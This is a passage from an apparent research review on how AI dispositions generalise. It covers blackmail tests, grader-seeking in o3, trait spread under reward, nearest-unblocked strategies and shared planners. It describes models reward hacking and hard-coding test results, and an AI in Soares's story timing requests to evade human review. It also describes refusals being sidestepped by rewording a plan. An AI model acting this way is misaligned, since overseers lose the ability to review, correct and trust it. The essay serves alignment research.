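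The two approaches differed more on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed a similar difference. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

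Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. In one comparison that supports this particularly well, they skipped the last step in preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 percent. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the quality of the answers. But the rewriting may have improved the advice in other ways besides giving better reasons.

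Training models on both documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The spread still had limits. A model can learn a good deal about a character without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

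Jack Lindsey, who leads related work at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues had tried many datasets and most of the versions they tested did less well.

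*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more transfer. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery, working on one problem at a time. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. However, two tests of deception are much more alike than giving advice and resisting blackmail, so these results do not show how widely the new dispositions generalize. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but this is evidence about the methods, not about whether a disposition spreads across contexts within one model.

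### Learning what the grader wants

Critics of shard theory expected varied training to produce agents that aim for reward itself. There is now some evidence for this. In one test, a version of an OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader, which scores the model's answers, rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

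Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this tendency without relying on what a model writes about its reasons. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage they made two versions:

1. They trained the first version on invented articles, papers and textbooks stating that graders reward one way of writing a Python program, while users prefer another.
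2. They trained the second version on documents stating the reverse.
3. They gave both versions ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate(grader likes f, user dislikes f) − rate(grader dislikes f, user likes f)

where f is the first style. As an invented example, if the first version uses f in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The opposition matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and follow it to please them.

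The gap tended to grow during the o3 run. When Højmark and colleagues set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap stayed close to zero. The model had become more responsive to graders, not to authorities in general.

The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or completion, which made much less difference to the early version.

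Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on their tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training raised the gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had taken up cheating less strongly. Since gpt-oss-120b started at 33 points, a model can have a sizeable gap without being specifically trained to cheat.

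Cheating alone would not show that a model has a general goal. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which would be a narrow heuristic that doesn't involve the grader. A model with a large grader gap does something broader, because it applies a newly learned fact about graders to its work. But it could do this without search, by following a heuristic with very wide scope, such as "do what the grader likes."

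The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training by reward, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so the result does not refute the finding for o3, but it does show that training by reward need not produce a measurable preference for graders.

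Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as somewhere between having context-bound habits and having a general goal. It says they often take shortcuts to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. This behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but it increasingly resembles a broad motivation to do well in training and evaluation.

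### How reward spreads traits it does not target

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for this that biologists already use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, the change from one training step to the next is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability.

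Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers defer to the user, and one training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely. The equation then gives a deference rate of 24 percent, whether the reward was for deference or for something that happened to accompany it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A model that is weak at arithmetic can easily earn reward by copying a fairly reliable hint.

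The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so this experiment shows how a trait becomes common within one context, but not whether it reaches others. In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues also confirmed that a trait cannot spread if none of the possible answers shows it, which supports the point that training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

### Why variety favours strategies that work everywhere

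Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. In any one environment, several strategies can earn reward. A model might learn a trick that works only on that kind of task, or it might work out what the grader checks and supply it.
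2. When an attempt succeeds, training strengthens the strategy behind it.
3. Success in one environment strengthens only the tricks that apply there. It can strengthen a general strategy for use in all of them.
4. If the total amount of training stays the same, adding environments leaves less practice for each trick. The general strategy still benefits from all the practice.

Suppose, for illustration, that training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the environments. The trick for each environment starts at 0 points, and a general strategy, which is harder to learn, starts at −5. Each round adds 1 point to the trick for that round's environment and 0.1 points to the general strategy. By the end, the general strategy has gained 10 points, for a score of 5.

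| Environments | Final score of each trick | Final score of the general strategy | What the model mostly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | Tricks |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | The general strategy |

If the general strategy started 8 points behind instead, it would need more than 50 environments to win. *Physics of RL*, an essay with its own toy model of reward-seeking, finds a similar trade-off. The less likely a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be for reward-seeking to become dominant.

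The argument resembles Wentworth's point that varied problems favour general methods, but it applies to motives as well as skills. Variety would favour more than reward-seeking, since arithmetic and checking one's work are also useful in many environments. It would favour honesty too if honesty earned reward everywhere, but a grader that sometimes rewards a convincing falsehood would give reward-seeking an advantage over honesty.

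The third step is the least certain. If a model can easily tell its environments apart, it may learn a separate version of the general strategy in each, so success in one would do little to strengthen the versions learned in the others. Claude behaves differently in chats than in tasks with tools, which suggests that such separation occurs in practice.

Kutasov and colleagues have some direct evidence that variety in training helps. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions from the developer to chat environments for safety training. Although the model never needed the tools and the users' requests did not change, its behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster than without these additions. The growth of the grader gap in o3 is weaker evidence for the prediction, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not vary how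 diverse the training was.

### When a disposition spreads

The better explanation for emergent misalignment is that training changed a representation the model already used in many contexts. Variety in the data cannot explain it, because the harmful data in those experiments was narrow. The advice data may have worked in the same way, by changing how the model represents the assistant's character. Training on cases like the tests could succeed by teaching the model a narrower rule, such as refusing a certain kind of trap, and its benefits were largely limited to cases of that kind.

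A disposition therefore seems most likely to stay in the context where it was learned when a narrow rule earns as much reward as a broad one and the model can recognise where the rule applies. It is more likely to spread if training changes something the model uses in every context, or if training is so varied that the model gets little practice with each separate rule. Researchers could test these explanations by training models on equal amounts of data and independently varying the number of contexts and whether the examples include reasons.

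The evidence supports shard theory's view that goals can depend on context, but not the stronger idea that narrow training produces only narrow goals. It also shows a weakness in the claim that researchers can predict a model's goals from its history of rewards. People see giving advice about someone else's dilemma as very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer, and Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that training on the first improved behavior in the second. Researchers might make better predictions by comparing the model's activations in the two situations before training, and they could test whether dispositions spread further between situations that the model represents similarly.

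## What each picture implies for the arrival of dangerous strategies

The harm a model with a harmful goal can do is limited by the strategies available to it, which might include deceiving a supervisor, breaking into a server or hiding a failed test. Whether these strategies become available together or one at a time depends largely on whether the model uses one planner for all of them.

### Why blocking one route may not be enough

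A planner chooses whichever available route serves its goal best, so if someone blocks that route, it takes the next best one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that aims to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. Its programmers penalise that plan without changing the goal that made it attractive, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it starts looking for a new one.

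The argument applies to systems that search in domains with too many options to list. Tic-tac-toe has few enough squares that a programmer can forbid the centre one and check that no other serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical that might substitute for heroin.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites a real example: Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. When the rules changed, it several times found a similar strategy that was still legal.

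In reply to Yudkowsky, the safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that patching an explicit goal in this way looks doomed, but he expected sensible developers to avoid such designs for that reason. Developers of language models do not write in a goal as a formula. The argument still applies to these models if training produces a search anyway.

### Deception from skills that are not deceptive

Nate Soares, another safety researcher, argues in an essay on deep deceptiveness that general skills could combine to deceive people without any module dedicated to deception. Developers might hope to remove deception by training a model to avoid deceptive thoughts. The essay tells a story about an AI that has been trained to shut down any thought leading towards deception and that sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people.

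1. The AI has a general habit of simplifying its plans and checking them for flaws. This leads it to notice that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the AI cannot think about that.
2. It tries to work out what causes the delays, but its thoughts keep stalling because they come too close to deception.
3. It turns to another general habit, translating a difficult problem into an abstract one. The result is a graph in which some nodes stand for the human operators, and numbers show how carefully each of them checks the AI's work.
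4. It searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so much smaller requests.

The AI has found a way around careful review without having any thought that its training would have flagged. Extending the training to cover graphs might damage its ability to play strategy games or route network traffic, which use the same format. Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit it.

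Soares calls the story fanciful, and it shows only that such a combination is conceivable. One reader asked why the AI would resort to a graph when something more mundane might work. Another pointed out that this AI wants to solve the laboratory problem but has no comparable desire to be honest. If it wanted both, it could use the same skills to notice that a plan was becoming deceptive and look for a better one. A shared planner can serve good goals as well as bad ones, so much depends on which goals training produces.

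### What a patchwork would leave out

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two researchers, discusses whether an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project would also think of hacking into a server to get more computer chips.

If an AI relies on context-bound heuristics, it might not consider hacking when it plans, even if it knows how to break into a server. It could have learned to combine the tactics that human researchers use, and if hacking was never among them, the idea would not come up. Similarly, a system might search for chess moves but only repeat jokes it has heard.

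On the heuristics view, each harmful strategy needs its own practised skills. If developers train one strategy away, the model may fall back on another it already knows, but it won't construct a new one. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly fell back on "habit" as a rhyme when researchers suppressed "rabbit".

The other researcher replied that research breaks down this separation by teaching the habit of noticing that something is missing, working out how to get it and then continuing. A model that has done this in thousands of settings has learned to widen the range of things it plans about. A genuinely new project would also include more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than finding extra chips does.

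The first researcher could not refute this but was unsure whether intuition was the right way to measure how different two situations are. The doubt is reasonable, because the studies of how trained goals spread found that people are bad at judging which situations a model treats as similar.

### A toy model with a shared planner

A simple model, with invented numbers, makes the contrast clearer. Suppose a system's chance of succeeding at strategy i is

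sᵢ = q × kᵢ

where q is its planning ability, shared by all strategies, and kᵢ is its skill at the specific tasks that strategy i requires. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a strategy is usable only if it succeeds at least half the time.

| Strategy | Specific skill (k) | Success with weak shared planner (q = 0.2) | Success with strong shared planner (q = 0.8) | Success with separate planners, only A's improved to 0.8 |
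|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 18% | 72% | 72% |
| B | 0.8 | 16% | 64% | 16% |
| C | 0.7 | 14% | 56% | 14% |
| D | 0.3 | 6% | 24% | 6% |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies every success rate by four and makes A, B and C usable. Each strategy becomes usable when q reaches 0.5/kᵢ, which is about 0.56 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.71 for C. Planning ability could therefore improve steadily for a long time without making any strategy usable, and then a modest further improvement could make three usable.

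The last column assumes that each strategy has its own planner and that training improves only A's. If developers then block A, the best remaining strategy succeeds only 16 percent of the time. With a strong shared planner, the system can switch to B and succeed 64 percent of the time, so blocking A lowers its success rate only a little.

Specific skills still matter. With a strong shared planner, raising the skill for D from 0.3 to 0.7 makes D usable, with a 56 percent success rate, and leaves the other strategies unchanged. D would succeed only 20 percent of the time with a weak planner, even with perfect skill.

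Specific skills may help explain why some threats arrive before others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that threats from AI are materialising faster in cybersecurity than elsewhere, and attributes this to the digital setting and the skills that AI development rewards.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. A good planner might find ways to gain missing skills, which would raise k as well. Strategies can also support one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that several moderate abilities can be effective together, so testing each strategy separately could miss a danger.

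### Why benchmark scores do not settle it

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as they would if a shared planning ability drove performance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) calculated the weighted sum of test scores that best accounts for the differences between models, and this sum explained about half the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79 percent for a more recent set of models and tests.

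Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The toy model has the same ambiguity, since raising q by 10 percent and raising every k by 10 percent have identical effects on success.

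Weak evidence favours the contingent world. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were unusually good at working as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that Anthropic's work on agents did not fully carry over to those other skills. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer in which the share of variance explained by a single factor fell from as much as 92 percent to about 64 percent as models specialising in reasoning appeared.

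The two worlds differ more in what they imply for harmful strategies. Developers train models to write code and solve equations but do not deliberately train them to deceive supervisors. In a contingent world, skill at deception should therefore lag behind, except where it overlaps with something useful, whereas in a deep world it would improve along with everything else. We could test which world we are in by training a model to plan in one domain, then measuring its planning in another that requires none of the same specific skills, which adding more ordinary benchmarks would not reveal.

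### Broad heuristics that work together in writing

A model may act as if it had a planner inside its network without having one. The language models in the rhyme studies planned in a piecemeal way, but a model that reasons in writing can combine many broad heuristics. It might have learned to list what is missing, split a task into parts, and try something similar when an approach fails. Each heuristic can work from the text the others produced, and together they can carry out a search, like the simple rule that explored both arms of a graph. If the network also represents concepts in a shared format, these heuristics may work on unfamiliar subjects.

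The two researchers in the dialogue disagreed about this case. One thought more capable systems might just have memorised better habits, which together produce planning without any more internal search. The other argued that once the pieces form a robust planner, people should predict the system's behaviour from the planner as a whole, because the planner will generalise differently from the network that writes each step.

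The second approach seems better for judging danger. In the toy model, q would measure how well the habits work together. The same habits help with debugging a program and evading a supervisor, so improving them would raise the chance of success at both, even if no part of the network were a planner.

Written planning gives a supervisor something to read, as long as the model has to write out the important steps and does so openly. But whether a model refuses a harmful plan may depend on how the plan is worded. It might refuse to "avoid the reviewer" and still agree to "reduce delays at the approval stage". This would be a more ordinary version of the translation in Soares's story.

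### Finding the search and changing its goal

If a network does contain a general planner, developers might be able to use it to make the system safe. In 2022, Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of something it would be good for the system to pursue, such as what the user intends.
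2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept becomes its goal.

The method assumes that the network has a suitable concept and that training has produced a search whose goal can be set to that concept. If so, developers could set the right goal directly instead of hoping that training instils it. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps retargeting as the final step of Wentworth's plan and treats understanding how minds form natural concepts as the main bottleneck.

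The main objection is that there may be no separable search to retarget. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, the safety researcher Rohin Shah argued, like Vendrov, that search takes more computation than heuristics. A network might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work is in coming up with them. Changing the goal used to compare plans might not change which plans the network considers. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its rules for judging whether a move helps to win would be little use if its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible.

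Wentworth replied that relaxing constraints can supply heuristics for the new goal too, so developers would only need to change the goal of the "outermost call", the top-level search that sets subgoals for the other searches. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but still expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their domains.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) looked for a retargetable search in a small transformer that plays Craftax, a game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Probes for the agent's next goal did no better than probes on the raw input, and steering with them did not change what the agent pursued.

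Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on single goals, such as killing cows or making torches, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new goal as the specially trained copy. Transferring the weights for two goals usually made it pursue both. The researcher interpreted these weights as controlling goal-specific reflexes, much like shards, and found no long-range planner that could take an arbitrary goal. A result from one small agent is weak evidence about large language models, but it shows that people can change what an agent pursues without finding a search process inside it.

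Wentworth suggested that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The written planner is a reason to doubt this, because it could pursue many goals without containing a component that developers could rewire. They can change the goal in its instructions, but that does not change the habits that determine which options it writes down.

### Shaping many dispositions instead

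Developers can also train a system to reject harmful actions, whatever goal those actions would serve. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this approach tolerates more error than giving an AI long-term goals. A slightly wrong goal could be disastrous if a very capable system pursued it as hard as possible, but a disposition to refuse harmful options can be strange or imperfect as long as it works in the dangerous situations the system meets.

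This suits a patchwork system, because developers can discourage each strategy as it appears. The main objection is that a shared planner may find a strategy that none of the dispositions covers, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument does not rule this out. In the toy model with a strong planner, blocking A and B would still leave C usable.

Dispositions would have to cover strategies that nobody had listed. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers giving an AI enough examples of restrictions that it could infer others, such as not imprisoning small children. The danger is that the AI learns to manipulate the people who supply the examples. Anthropic's success with training on ethical advice suggests that dispositions can generalize well beyond their training data, though it does not show that they would cover the strategies a much better planner could find.

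Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not extend to those domains. Others argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have. Under close supervision, people can correct a system's disposition whenever it fails to cover a new strategy. This will be much harder if several strategies become usable before people have dealt with the first.
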